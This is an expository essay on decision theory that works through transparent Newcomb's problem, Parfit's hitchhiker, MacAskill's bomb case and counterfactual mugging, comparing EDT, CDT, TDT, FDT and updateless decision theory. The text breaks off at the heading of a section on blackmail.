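When the boxes were opaque, the agent's output could affect the money through the forecast as well as through the act. Once the agent updates on seeing a full box, the forecast has a known value and that path is blocked. Let $O$ be what the algorithm returns when it sees a full box. Naive TDT then compares

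$$E[U \mid \text{full},\, do(O=\text{one})] = 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$E[U \mid \text{full},\, do(O=\text{both})] = 1{,}001{,}000$$

and takes both boxes. EDT and CDT arrive at the same two numbers. For EDT, the act was valuable as evidence about what was in the box, and an agent that can see the money needs no such evidence.

All three theories also take both boxes when the large one is empty. The predictor can foresee this, so their followers rarely see a full box. MacDermott and colleagues compare what such an agent expects before it looks with what it would expect if it left the small box whenever the large one was full:

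$$\text{Always takes both: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

$$\text{Takes one if full: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

An EDT or CDT agent would bind itself in advance to leaving the small box if it could. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because it expects $11,000 if it can see the money, but if it can't, it takes one box and expects $990,000. *Functional Decision Theory* treats this as a serious fault, because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. The same criticism applies to naive TDT, which also takes one box when the boxes are opaque and both when they are transparent. A CDT agent wouldn't pay for the blindfold, because it takes both boxes either way.

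Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may want to restrict its later choices. Schwarz thinks taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though people who leave the thousand dollars end up richer.

Neal's point that the person choosing may be the predictor's simulation applies here too. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that seeing the money doesn't rule this out, because the predictor also has to show the simulated agent a full box. With two simulations for every real choice, the post puts the probability of being simulated at two-thirds. If the agent cares about the real agent's money, EDT and CDT then both recommend taking only one box.

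### Predicting an act that depends on the prediction

The exact wording of the predictor's rule matters. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box, whatever the agent sees. The forecast and the act now depend on each other, so a graph of them has arrows in both directions. This makes a cycle, which a Bayes net cannot contain.

The problem isn't just one of drawing. An agent can follow any of four rules, and only two of them allow the predictor exactly one correct forecast:

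| Agent's rule | Forecasts of the act that would come true | Large box, if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box | Payoff with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | "One box" | Full | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | "Both boxes" | Empty | 1,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | Either | Full | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Neither | Empty | 0 |

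An agent that takes one box only when the large box is empty makes every forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues note that this problem doesn't depend on assumptions about causes. Such an agent also contradicts the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find the box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by stipulating that no agent may follow such a rule.

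The usual version of the problem avoids it without excluding any agents. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which the agent's rule determines even if the agent never sees one. Each of the four rules then leads to a single outcome, as the last two columns of the table show.

The best rule for the agent depends on the predictor's condition for filling the large box. Yudkowsky describes a version from Drescher's book *Good and Real* in which the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take one box whether the large box looks full or empty. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time. An agent that always takes one box wins an average of $990,000. An agent that takes one box only when the large one is full wins an average of $10,990, because the predictor usually leaves the large box empty. Following the better rule means leaving the thousand dollars even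 in the one game in a hundred when the agent can see that the large box is empty.

### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues draw the agent's rule as part of the graph. In a *mechanised causal graph*, each ordinary variable has an additional parent called its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability distribution given its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of a forecast is the way the predictor makes it. For the transparent boxes the arrows are:

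- Decision rule → Act
- Decision rule → Forecast's mechanism
- Forecast's mechanism → Forecast
- Forecast → Act
- Forecast → Money
- Act → Money

This graph has no cycle. The paper draws the general lesson that an accurate forecast should depend on an agent's decision rule and never on the act itself.

The paper then sorts decision theories in two ways. A theory is *evidential* if it conditions on the agent's choice, *causal* if it intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and *functional* if it intervenes in a graph whose arrows also include logical dependence, like the arrow between the twins' policies in the prisoner's dilemma. It is also either *updateful*, meaning that it picks an act after conditioning on what the agent has observed, or *updateless*, meaning that it picks a whole decision rule without doing so. With $A$ for the act, $R$ for the decision rule and $x$ for the observation,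 this gives six theories:

| Theory | What it maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, large one full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $E[U \mid A, x]$ | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | $E[U \mid do(A), x]$ | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | $E[U \mid do(A), x]$, logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | $E[U \mid R]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
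| Updateless CDT | $E[U \mid do(R)]$ | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | $E[U \mid do(R)]$, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, whether an agent takes the thousand dollars depends only on whether its theory updates on what the agent sees. Agents following any of the three updateless theories leave the money, even under updateless CDT, which includes no logical dependence. To get this result, an agent has to choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on the observation. Choosing a rule isn't enough by itself, because if the agent holds the full box fixed while comparing rules, they differ only in what it does next, and the rule of taking both boxes earns a thousand dollars more.

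Updateless theories also differ in how easily an agent could learn what it needs to know. Updateless CDT could in principle use an experiment that assigns decision rules to agents at random. Updateless EDT needs only records of how well agents with different rules have done. According to the paper, it is probably good enough to replace FDT, which depends on logical interventions that nobody knows how to measure.

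Naive TDT gives the same three verdicts as updateful FDT and is closer to it than to any other theory in the table. Both take account of logical dependence and update on what they have seen, but they set different nodes. Updateful FDT sets the act, and the paper reverses the arrow between rule and act so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. Naive TDT sets the algorithm node, which is already above the act, so it needs no reversed arrow. MacDermott and colleagues present updateful FDT as a theory that, as far as they know, nobody had published, and they compare it with Spohn's. They don't intend it as a description of TDT. Yudkowsky's own version of TDT matches the updateful FDT row even less closely than naive TDT does, as another problem shows.

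### Paying the driver

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take the agent to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but she can read faces well enough to detect a lie 99% of the time. Both are entirely selfish.

An EDT or CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying once it is in the city. It knows this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there. *Functional Decision Theory* values the agent's life at $1,000,000 and shows that the problem then has the same structure as the transparent boxes problem. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the thousand dollars.

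Yet many people who would take both boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the problems are presented. A death in the desert is easier to imagine than an empty box, and refusing to pay betrays someone who has just saved your life. Any decision theory can accept gratitude as a good reason to pay, but the agent in the story is selfish and so would not pay out of gratitude.

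Yudkowsky has said several times that a TDT agent pays the driver. In July 2009, when he published his list of unsolved problems, he said that TDT already covered the hitchhiker, along with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. He explained that the theory works when the other party's decision is a function of the agent's own choice in that case, and the driver's decision meets this condition. A month later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* listed the hitchhiker as a problem that TDT solves and that both CDT and EDT fail. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, explains that a TDT agent pays even without being updateless, because it reasons that if its algorithm for what to do in the city had returned "refuse to pay", it would have died in the desert.

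The naive recipe doesn't allow this reasoning if updating on an observation means holding it fixed. The agent can see that it is in the city, so refusing saves $1,000 and costs nothing. Yudkowsky's agent treats its arrival in the city as one of the things that depend on its output, and recomputes it. His 2009 formula also calls for a counterfactual, and in Pearl's framework answering a counterfactual question takes three steps:

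1. Use the observation to update the error terms.
2. Set the variable in question.
3. Recompute everything downstream, including whatever was observed.

Readers still disagree about whether TDT pays because an agent that keeps its observations fixed refuses, while one that recomputes them can pay.

Recomputing isn't quite the same as choosing a policy in advance, because the agent still uses the observation to learn how reliable the predictor was. In the version with boxes, let $r$ be the probability that the agent gave, before looking, to returning "one box" on seeing a full box. Once it sees the full box, the probability that the predictor forecast correctly is

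$$\alpha = \frac{0.99\,r}{0.99\,r + 0.01\,(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is 50%, then $\alpha$ is 99%, and the recomputed values are 990,010 for returning "one box" and 11,000 for returning "both boxes", the same as for the two policies. But suppose the agent was almost certain that it would take both boxes, with $r$ at 0.1%. A full box now suggests that the predictor has made a mistake, and $\alpha$ falls to 9%. The agent concludes that if it had been a one-boxer, the same mistake would probably have left the box empty. It values "one box" at about 91,000 and "both boxes" at about 911,000, so it takes both, as it expected to. The recommendation changes when $r$ is about 1%. Whether TDT recommends leaving the thousand dollars can therefore depend on how likely the agent initially thought it was to take one box.

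Recomputing also makes no difference when the observed fact doesn't depend on the agent's output, as with the result of a coin toss.

### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has an example in which choosing by policy looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected the agent to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

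EDT and CDT recommend paying the $100. So does naive TDT if it holds its observations fixed, since the bomb is in plain view. FDT recommends the left box. Suppose that the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and let $B$ be the cost in dollars of burning to death. Before the prediction, the expected costs of the two policies are

$$\text{Right on seeing a bomb: } (1-10^{-24}) \times 100 \approx 100$$

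$$\text{Left on seeing a bomb: } 10^{-24} \times B$$

The policy of taking the left box is cheaper unless $B$ is more than about $10^{26}$ dollars. An agent with this policy almost never sees a bomb, but if it does, it must still take the left box and burn to save $100.

MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. The agent has no probabilities to weigh, so every decision theory ought to agree.

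Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to someone looking at two full boxes. She is certain what each act would bring, so the principle requires her to take both. It also requires a selfish hitchhiker who has reached the city to refuse to pay. MacAskill can accept this because he evaluates characters separately from acts. Anyone who thinks the act of paying is itself rational must reject the principle, and then needs another reason to avoid the bomb.

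The bomb may seem so much worse because the better policy kills the agent in a rare game, and MacAskill's story begins in that game. In every other game, the agent loses nothing by following the policy. With transparent boxes, an agent that follows the better policy gives up a thousand dollars in 99% of games, but it gets a million each time.

Demski replied to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* along these lines. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it. The procedure gives each possible situation a probability, and we should judge agents by how well they do across all of them. MacAskill mentions an error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, so taking the left box is the better policy by that standard.

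MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Her earlier probabilities favour avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Even by her earlier probabilities, the best policy is to taste both and choose whichever she likes. This answer works for sandwiches because no one decides what to serve by predicting what she will do after tasting them. In ordinary cases like this, choosing the best policy and updating lead to the same act. In the bomb case they lead to different acts, so the sandwich example doesn't settle which is right there.

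The forum posts *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defend taking the left box by appealing to the link between the agent and the simulation. If both run the same decision procedure, then when the agent takes the left box, the simulation almost certainly did too, and the predictor left no bomb. This shows that such an agent would hardly ever face MacAskill's situation, but it is little comfort to an agent who is already looking at the bomb.

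Another commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, and the predictor will leave the real one empty. A real agent that finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless theory recommends paying $100, because the predictor never examined how the agent responds to bombs. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too, because then an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether it is real or simulated itself. A purely selfish agent may reason that it should pay, since its choice can't hurt it if it is simulated, and the left box will kill it if it is real. The commenter grants that the objection succeeds for people who are selfish in this way. An updateless agent can't share their attitude, because it values whole histories of the world and gives no special weight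 to the copy it happens to be.

The 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* proposes to stop treating such verdicts as part of decision theory. It describes taking the left box as cooperating with one's past self, and argues that this makes the recommendations less counterintuitive without changing them. The proposal clarifies where people disagree. Most people accept that a promise can be binding even after keeping it has become bad for the person who made it. But the agent facing the bomb never made a promise, and has to decide whether it is bound by one it would have been glad to make.

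## Counterfactual mugging: paying after a lost coin toss

A timeless agent can pay the driver in the city if it treats its arrival as depending on its own output, but a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's output. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor that the agent knows to be honest tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000 and offers nothing in return. On heads, it gives the agent $1,000,000, provided the agent would have paid on tails. The predictor explains these rules, says the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

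Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). His stakes were $100 and $10,000, so before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. He also ruled out easy solutions. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that would punish it for refusing. It will never meet the predictor again. The coin is deterministic, so people who think every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality can't tell themselves that another version of them got the money.

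### The net before and after the toss

A full Bayes net for the larger stakes has eight arrows:

- Algorithm node → Agent's decision
- Coin → Agent's decision
- Algorithm node → Simulated decision
- The constant "tails" → Simulated decision
- Simulated decision → Predictor's payment
- Coin → Predictor's payment
- Agent's decision → Money
- Predictor's payment → Money

The constant is there because the predictor always works out what the agent would do on tails, even when the coin has landed heads. Most of the other nodes only pass on what they receive, so the modeller can merge them, as in Newcomb's problem. Two arrows remain, one from the algorithm node to the money and one from the coin to the money:

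| What the algorithm returns for "tails" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | 499,500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that hasn't yet heard how the coin landed sets the algorithm node and finds

$$E[U \mid do(O=\text{pay})] = 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

This calculation treats each dollar as equally valuable, but the result also holds for fairly risk-averse agents. An agent with logarithmic utility in wealth should agree in advance to pay if it owns more than about $1,001. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate either. If it is right with probability $p$, an agent willing to pay gains an average of $500{,}000p - 500$ dollars, and an unwilling one gains $500{,}000(1-p)$. Being willing to pay is better when $p$ exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

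Naive TDT, however, updates on everything it has observed before it sets the node. Once the coin is known to be tails, the heads column has a weight of zero:

$$E[U \mid \text{tails},\, do(O=\text{pay})] = -1{,}000$$

$$E[U \mid \text{tails},\, do(O=\text{refuse})] = 0$$

So the agent refuses to pay the $1,000, although a minute earlier it would have agreed because agreeing had an expected gain of $499,500.

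Every probability in the updated net is correct, unlike in the physical graph of the two calculators, which gave plainly wrong ones. The coin did land tails, the agent will get nothing for its money, and the Markov condition holds. No arrow runs from the algorithm node to the coin, so recomputing everything downstream of the output doesn't change how the coin landed. The updated net is the same one we would draw for a stranger who asks for $1,000 without any story, and nobody thinks an agent should pay him.

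EDT and CDT also refuse to pay. The forum's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent on this problem, because they refuse when asked to pay but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Naive TDT is inconsistent in the same way, since it would agree if the predictor asked for a binding answer before revealing how the coin landed.

### Why updating usually does no harm

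The most direct diagnosis is that the agent should not have updated on the result of the coin toss. This is a drastic claim, since updating is the standard way to learn from evidence, so it helps to see why updating doesn't cause this trouble more often.

Let $\delta$ be a plan that prescribes an act $\delta(x)$ for each possible observation $x$. In an ordinary problem, the value of the plan before any observation is

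$$\sum_x P(x)\; E[U \mid x,\, \delta(x)]$$

Each act appears in one term of the sum, so someone who waits, observes $x$ and picks the best act for $x$ carries out the best plan without planning in advance. This fails in the mugging because the payoff after heads depends on $\delta(\text{tails})$. The act for tails therefore appears in both terms, and an agent that looks only at the tails term will get the sum wrong.

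Economists and statisticians have their own version of the conflict. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald set out a theory in which a decision-maker chooses a complete rule before seeing the data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that this approach is most natural when the decision-maker can commit to the rule, since otherwise she may want to abandon it once the data arrive. The paper calls a rule *credible* if she would have no incentive to deviate from it after any possible result. In the mugging, "pay on tails" is the best rule for an agent that updates, but it isn't credible. This describes the conflict precisely but doesn't settle whether the agent should follow the rule or its later preference.

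### An agent that may be the simulation

A second diagnosis is that the agent was right to update but updated on the wrong thing. Suppose that the predictor, like the one in Neal's argument for one-boxing, makes its forecast by running a conscious simulation of the agent, and that it tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. Then hearing "tails" doesn't prove that the coin landed tails, because the simulated agent hears it too. Suppose also that the agent, whether real or simulated, cares only about the money the real agent receives.

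How much this changes depends on when the predictor runs the simulation. It might do so only after heads, because only then does it need the forecast. One agent hears "tails" whichever way the coin falls (a simulated one after heads, the real one after tails), so an agent that hears it should give each a probability of 1/2. Paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

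which is exactly the figure from before the toss.

If the predictor instead runs the simulation before every toss, tails produces two agents that hear the word and heads produces one. Counting each of them equally, the chance of heads is 1/3. Naive TDT sets the output for all of them at once, and the real agent loses its money whenever the coin is tails, so paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1{,}000 \approx 332{,}667$$

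Some philosophers would keep the chance of heads at 1/2 here, reasoning that somebody was going to hear "tails" either way. The agent pays on both views, and so would a causal agent, which counts only the effects of its own act.

With a prize this large, almost any weighting favours paying, which hides a weakness in the method. If the prize is only $1,500 and the simulation still always runs, being willing to pay is worth $250 on average before the toss, but the naive TDT sum is 500 − 667, or −167, so the agent refuses. The method can also lead an agent to accept a losing bet. If the predictor asks for $101, offers only $100, and runs two simulations after heads and none after tails, the agent puts the chance of heads at 2/3 and expects to gain about $33 by paying, although the bet loses an average of 50 cents a game. The simulation argument reproduces the judgement made before the toss only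 when the numbers of listeners happen to be right.

It also has awkward premises. The predictor is supposed to be honest, but it tells its simulation something false whenever the coin lands heads. Nesov says only that the predictor can compute what the agent would do. If it does this by proof, without simulating anyone, an agent using naive TDT again refuses to pay. The outcome of the game would be the same in either case, so it is odd for the right choice to depend on whether the predictor's method involved any experiences.

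### The coin and the knowledge of the coin

The third diagnosis is that the net has a node for how the coin landed but none for what the agent knows about it. The net therefore represents "tails" as a fact about the universe, when it should be a fact about the agent's information.

Adding a node for the predictor's announcement, between the coin and the agent's decision, is the obvious repair, but it doesn't help by itself. The announcement is honest, so the probability of tails given the announcement is 1. Splitting the node in two, one for what the real agent hears and one for what the simulated agent hears, represents the situation better. But an agent would still need to know which of these nodes to update on, and a Bayes net has no variable for "what I heard".

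Still, the diagnosis does identify something the updated net has lost, which is that the algorithm's response to the word "tails" has effects even in a world where no real agent hears it. The full net represents this with the constant "tails" that feeds into the simulated decision. There, "tails" is an input to a computation that would give the same response however the coin had landed. One could therefore treat the agent's observations purely as inputs and never use them to rule out any worlds, as updateless decision theory does.

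### Whether timeless decision theory pays

Yudkowsky listed the mugging among his unsolved problems in July 2009, four months after Nesov posted it. He had no doubt that the agent should pay. An agent that expects to meet many such games will rewrite itself into one that pays, so only paying is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent able to change its own decision procedure would not change that answer. "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'," Yudkowsky wrote. By the time the predictor asks, he already knows that he isn't going to get the million. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know, but had no formal way to express this.

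A month later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledged that the theory still had open problems and added that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with an updateless theory.

Readers went on disagreeing about what TDT recommends, though that should have settled it. The wiki entry on TDT says the theory gets the mugging wrong because it updates before it calculates expected utility. An older entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, says TDT's answer is undefined, and reports an argument of Yudkowsky's that one should pay if the game is going to be repeated, to improve one's chances in later rounds. That argument doesn't need TDT, since a causal agent would also accept that paying now would cause later gains. Nesov had also ruled out later rounds.

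In the forum discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), someone asks for a yes or no. The reply is that TDT is underspecified, that Nesov says one can set it up by hand to pay, and that others doubt this. Another participant finds it hard to believe that a theory called timeless could recommend something different just because a minute has passed.

A comment on *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* explains what setting it up by hand would involve. With a suitable graph, a TDT agent can be made to agree with any updateless decision. For the mugging, such a graph could contain both outcomes of the toss side by side:

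- Algorithm node → Money in the heads world
- Algorithm node → Money in the tails world
- Money in the heads world → Utility
- Money in the tails world → Utility

This net contains both the heads world and the tails world, so learning that one is in the tails world removes nothing from it, and the agent pays. A sceptic who asked for a graph that would compel TDT to pay was told that no such graph could express what is real, though one could express what the agent cares about. According to the same discussion, TDT doesn't arrive at this graph naturally, so somebody has to add the unrealised world from outside.

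An agent using the naive recipe refuses to pay, and so does one using the version that recomputes whatever lies downstream of the output. A TDT agent pays only if the modeller has already decided that the heads world still counts, which seems to be a question that the theory was supposed to settle.

### Choosing without updating

Dai's proposal begins with a program that has access to its own source code $S$ and to a string $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string $Y$. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* the procedure goes roughly as follows:

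1. Represent each way the universe might be as a program, $P_1, P_2, \dots$, and give the programs fixed probabilities. Some of them call $S$ as a subroutine, or contain something logically equivalent to it.
2. Give a utility to each way in which these programs might run.
3. On receiving $X$, consider each possible output $Y$ in turn, and work out how all the programs would run if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$.
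4. Return the output with the highest expected utility over all the programs, using the probabilities from step 1.

With $E$ for a possible history of all the programs and $P_Y(E)$ for its probability if $S$ returns $Y$ on $X$, the output is

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\; U(E)$$

The agent uses the input $X$ to identify which of its possible outputs it is now choosing. The input never changes the probability of any world. Step 3 relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine", Dai's term for a black box that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each possible output. He left its contents as an open problem.

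For the mugging, the world is a short program that takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. If the coin is tails, the program runs $S$ on "tails" and subtracts 1,000 if the result is "pay". If the coin is heads, it runs the predictor's forecasting routine on $S$ and "tails", and adds 1,000,000 if the forecast is "pay". The agent receives the input "tails" and searches the program for every place where its response to that input makes a difference, finding one in each branch. It must inspect the forecasting routine to determine the routine's accuracy. If the routine is perfect, returning "pay" has a value of 499,500, so the agent pays.

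Dai gives an example in which an agent that never updates can still learn from what it observes. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball is red, an ordinary Bayesian says 4/9 for the second, and so does the updateless agent. It chooses the response to the history "red" that gives the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out. That response is used only in the orders that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those.

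The possible worlds fall into three groups for an agent that has just received $X$. In the first, the agent receives $X$. Worlds in the second contain no such agent and don't depend on how it would respond, so they add the same amount to every option and can be ignored. In the third, the agent never receives $X$, but something depends on what it would have done if it had. Updating discards both the second and third groups. This makes no difference with the urn, where the third group is empty, but in the mugging that group contains the heads world, where getting a million dollars depends on whether the agent would have paid after tails.

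Dai later found a gap in the procedure. It picks the best output for the input it receives, and he had assumed that this would produce the best overall strategy. In a comment on *UDT1.01*, he recalls that his original description never mentioned optimising the strategy as a whole. The two pumping stations show how the assumption can fail. Suppose one controller receives the input "north" and the other "south", with everything else as before. The town does best if exactly one of them opens its pump, and it doesn't matter which. A controller choosing its response to "north" has to guess how the same program responds to "south", and vice versa. Under the original procedure, each could guess that the other will keep its pump shut, and both would then open.

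The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it compactly. Writing $M(f,E)$ for the probability that history $E$ results from implementing $f$,

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\; U(E)$$

The agent finds the best mapping $f^*$ before looking at its input, and then returns $f^*(X)$. Both stations compute the same mapping, say "open for north, shut for south", and the pipe stays intact. In the mugging, only the response to "tails" matters, so agents using either version of UDT pay.

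### A promise nobody made

UDT is a clearly stated procedure that recommends paying, but this doesn't prove that paying is rational. An agent that has already seen that it lost the toss has some reason to object.

Almost everyone, including causal theorists, accepts that someone who heard about the game before the toss would be wise to commit to paying. But Nesov's agent hears about it only afterwards, when a causal agent has no reason to rewrite itself. Defenders of paying answer that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays should pay when asked. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells them that it would have given them the prize, but it worked out that they would have refused to pay on tails. They would then certainly wish they had been the sort of person who pays.

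An agent who has lost the toss can sincerely wish to be somebody who refuses, and only agents who have lost are asked to pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to measuring the rationality of a choice by how well people fare who are disposed to make it. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the people he considers irrational at least get a million dollars. In the mugging, a payer who is asked always ends up with less than a refuser who is asked. Anyone who says that payers do better must be averaging over both results of the toss, and the dispute is about whether the other result should count.

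Defenders reply to the charge of circularity that people who discuss the problem are working out beforehand how to reason in such cases, when both results of the toss are still possible and paying has the better average outcome. They add that a description without heads would describe a different problem, the one about the stranger with no story. This argument gives anyone now reading about muggings a good reason to resolve to pay in future ones. It is less clear whether it gives a reason to an agent that has never thought about the matter and is being asked to pay now.

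Paying seems more natural in a version with a lottery ticket. One commenter imagines a lottery with a $10,000 prize and two tickets left at $100 each. The seller comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour buys one for you with his own money. It loses. Most people would feel that they owe him the $100, even though they get nothing for repaying him. Other commenters pointed out that the neighbour is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and that he might have handed over the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him. Without the friendship and the gratitude, paying seems much less compelling.

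*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a case that depends on neither gratitude nor a superhuman being. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she reasons, then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Hiding a low card is therefore like paying the mugger, because it costs Alice 25 cents to reduce the loss she would have had if she had drawn a high card.

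People do keep secrets this way, refusing to answer harmless questions so that their silence will reveal nothing when a question isn't harmless, but they usually expect to play again. If Alice really plays only once, a critic of UDT can say that she should show the card, and that the example proves only that she would have liked to be more secretive.

### Caring about what didn't happen

The disagreement may be less about reasoning than about what an agent values. An updateless agent gives the heads world the same weight after the toss as before it. An agent that stops caring about the heads world once it learns that the coin landed tails will refuse to pay. It is hard to show that this agent has made an error, because it has no false beliefs and gets as much as it can of what it wants. On this view, the change of mind is a kind of selfishness, because the agent cares about both of its possible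 future selves before the toss and only about the one it turned out to be afterwards.

A symmetrical version of the game somewhat weakens the selfish agent's case for refusing. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $1,000, and then pays $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to get $999,000 and one that refuses on both sides is certain to get nothing, so the refuser can't argue that a policy of paying leaves the agent worse off on the unlucky side.

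The symmetrical game's implications for the original are disputed, because paying in the symmetrical game can be linked to a gain in the real world. In naive TDT, this link depends on how the modeller draws the nodes. If a single node represents the agent's answer to both results, setting it to "pay" after seeing tails brings in the million, so the agent pays. If the responses to heads and tails have separate nodes, paying on tails again costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so the agent refuses, as it would on heads. Someone could therefore pay in the symmetrical game because the two responses come from the same reasoning, and still refuse in the original, where no such link could produce a real gain. The symmetrical game is a serious problem for agents that treat each response separately, but it doesn't commit anyone to caring about a million dollars that never existed.

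The 2026 proposal treats such verdicts as cooperation with one's past self. It has the same problem here as in the bomb case, because the mugged agent never promised anything.

### Whose probabilities?

An updateless agent needs a fixed set of probabilities, and the mugging doesn't specify how far back the agent should go to find them. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the 0.5 in the usual calculation to the predictor's statement that it tossed a fair coin. So the agent learns both the rules and the result from the predictor, but accepts the rules and sets the result aside. No agent in Nesov's story ever knows the rules without knowing the result, so theorists have to construct that state for the calculation.

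If the agent evaluates its policy from further back, before it had heard of any predictor, it also has to consider other predictors it might have met. Commenters on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives the prize to people who would have refused to pay. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and the ordinary predictor otherwise. With a prize of $1,000,000 from either, being a payer is worth $499{,}500(1-p)$ and being a refuser is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$, so paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about 1/3. (One commenter, with a prize ten times the payment, put the limit at 9/29.) An updateless agent has to take No-mega into account even after the ordinary predictor turns up, whereas an agent that updates can then ignore it.

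Defenders reply that nobody has more reason to expect a No-mega than a being that rewards payers, so the two roughly cancel out, while the agent has some reason to take seriously the predictor that is actually asking for money. This is a plausible guess about how likely these beings were before any evidence came in, but an updateless agent's choice can depend on that guess indefinitely.

A similar question arises if some requests come from real predictors and the rest from con artists who would never have paid anybody. For each request from a real predictor, there is on average one game that came up heads and earned a payer $1,000,000. Paying everyone who asks is the better policy if more than one request in a thousand is real. In real life the proportion is surely far lower, which may be why refusing feels obviously right. Other commenters raised the stakes until the predictor was asking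 for fifteen murders. The replies included Yudkowsky's rule for such cases, that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met an honest predictor with this request.

*Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Real agents can't, and the difficulty grows when the predictor uses an unknown mathematical fact instead of a coin, because an agent may have no definite earlier state in which both answers were open. It is also unclear whether an updateless agent would stay updateless. Yudkowsky argued for paying on the grounds that an agent would rewrite itself to pay. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents that can modify themselves keep their properties, and find it implausible in general that one desirable property would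 last by itself. An argument that it lasts will rely on other features of the agent, which must also last.

Dai has become more doubtful about how much the theory achieved. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he recalls that UDT once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to deal with the mugging, Newcomb's problem, cooperation between twins and some puzzles about observers all at once. He adds that nobody knew then that its open problems would stay open for so long.

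## The blackmail letter: evidence that one's own choice helped to produce

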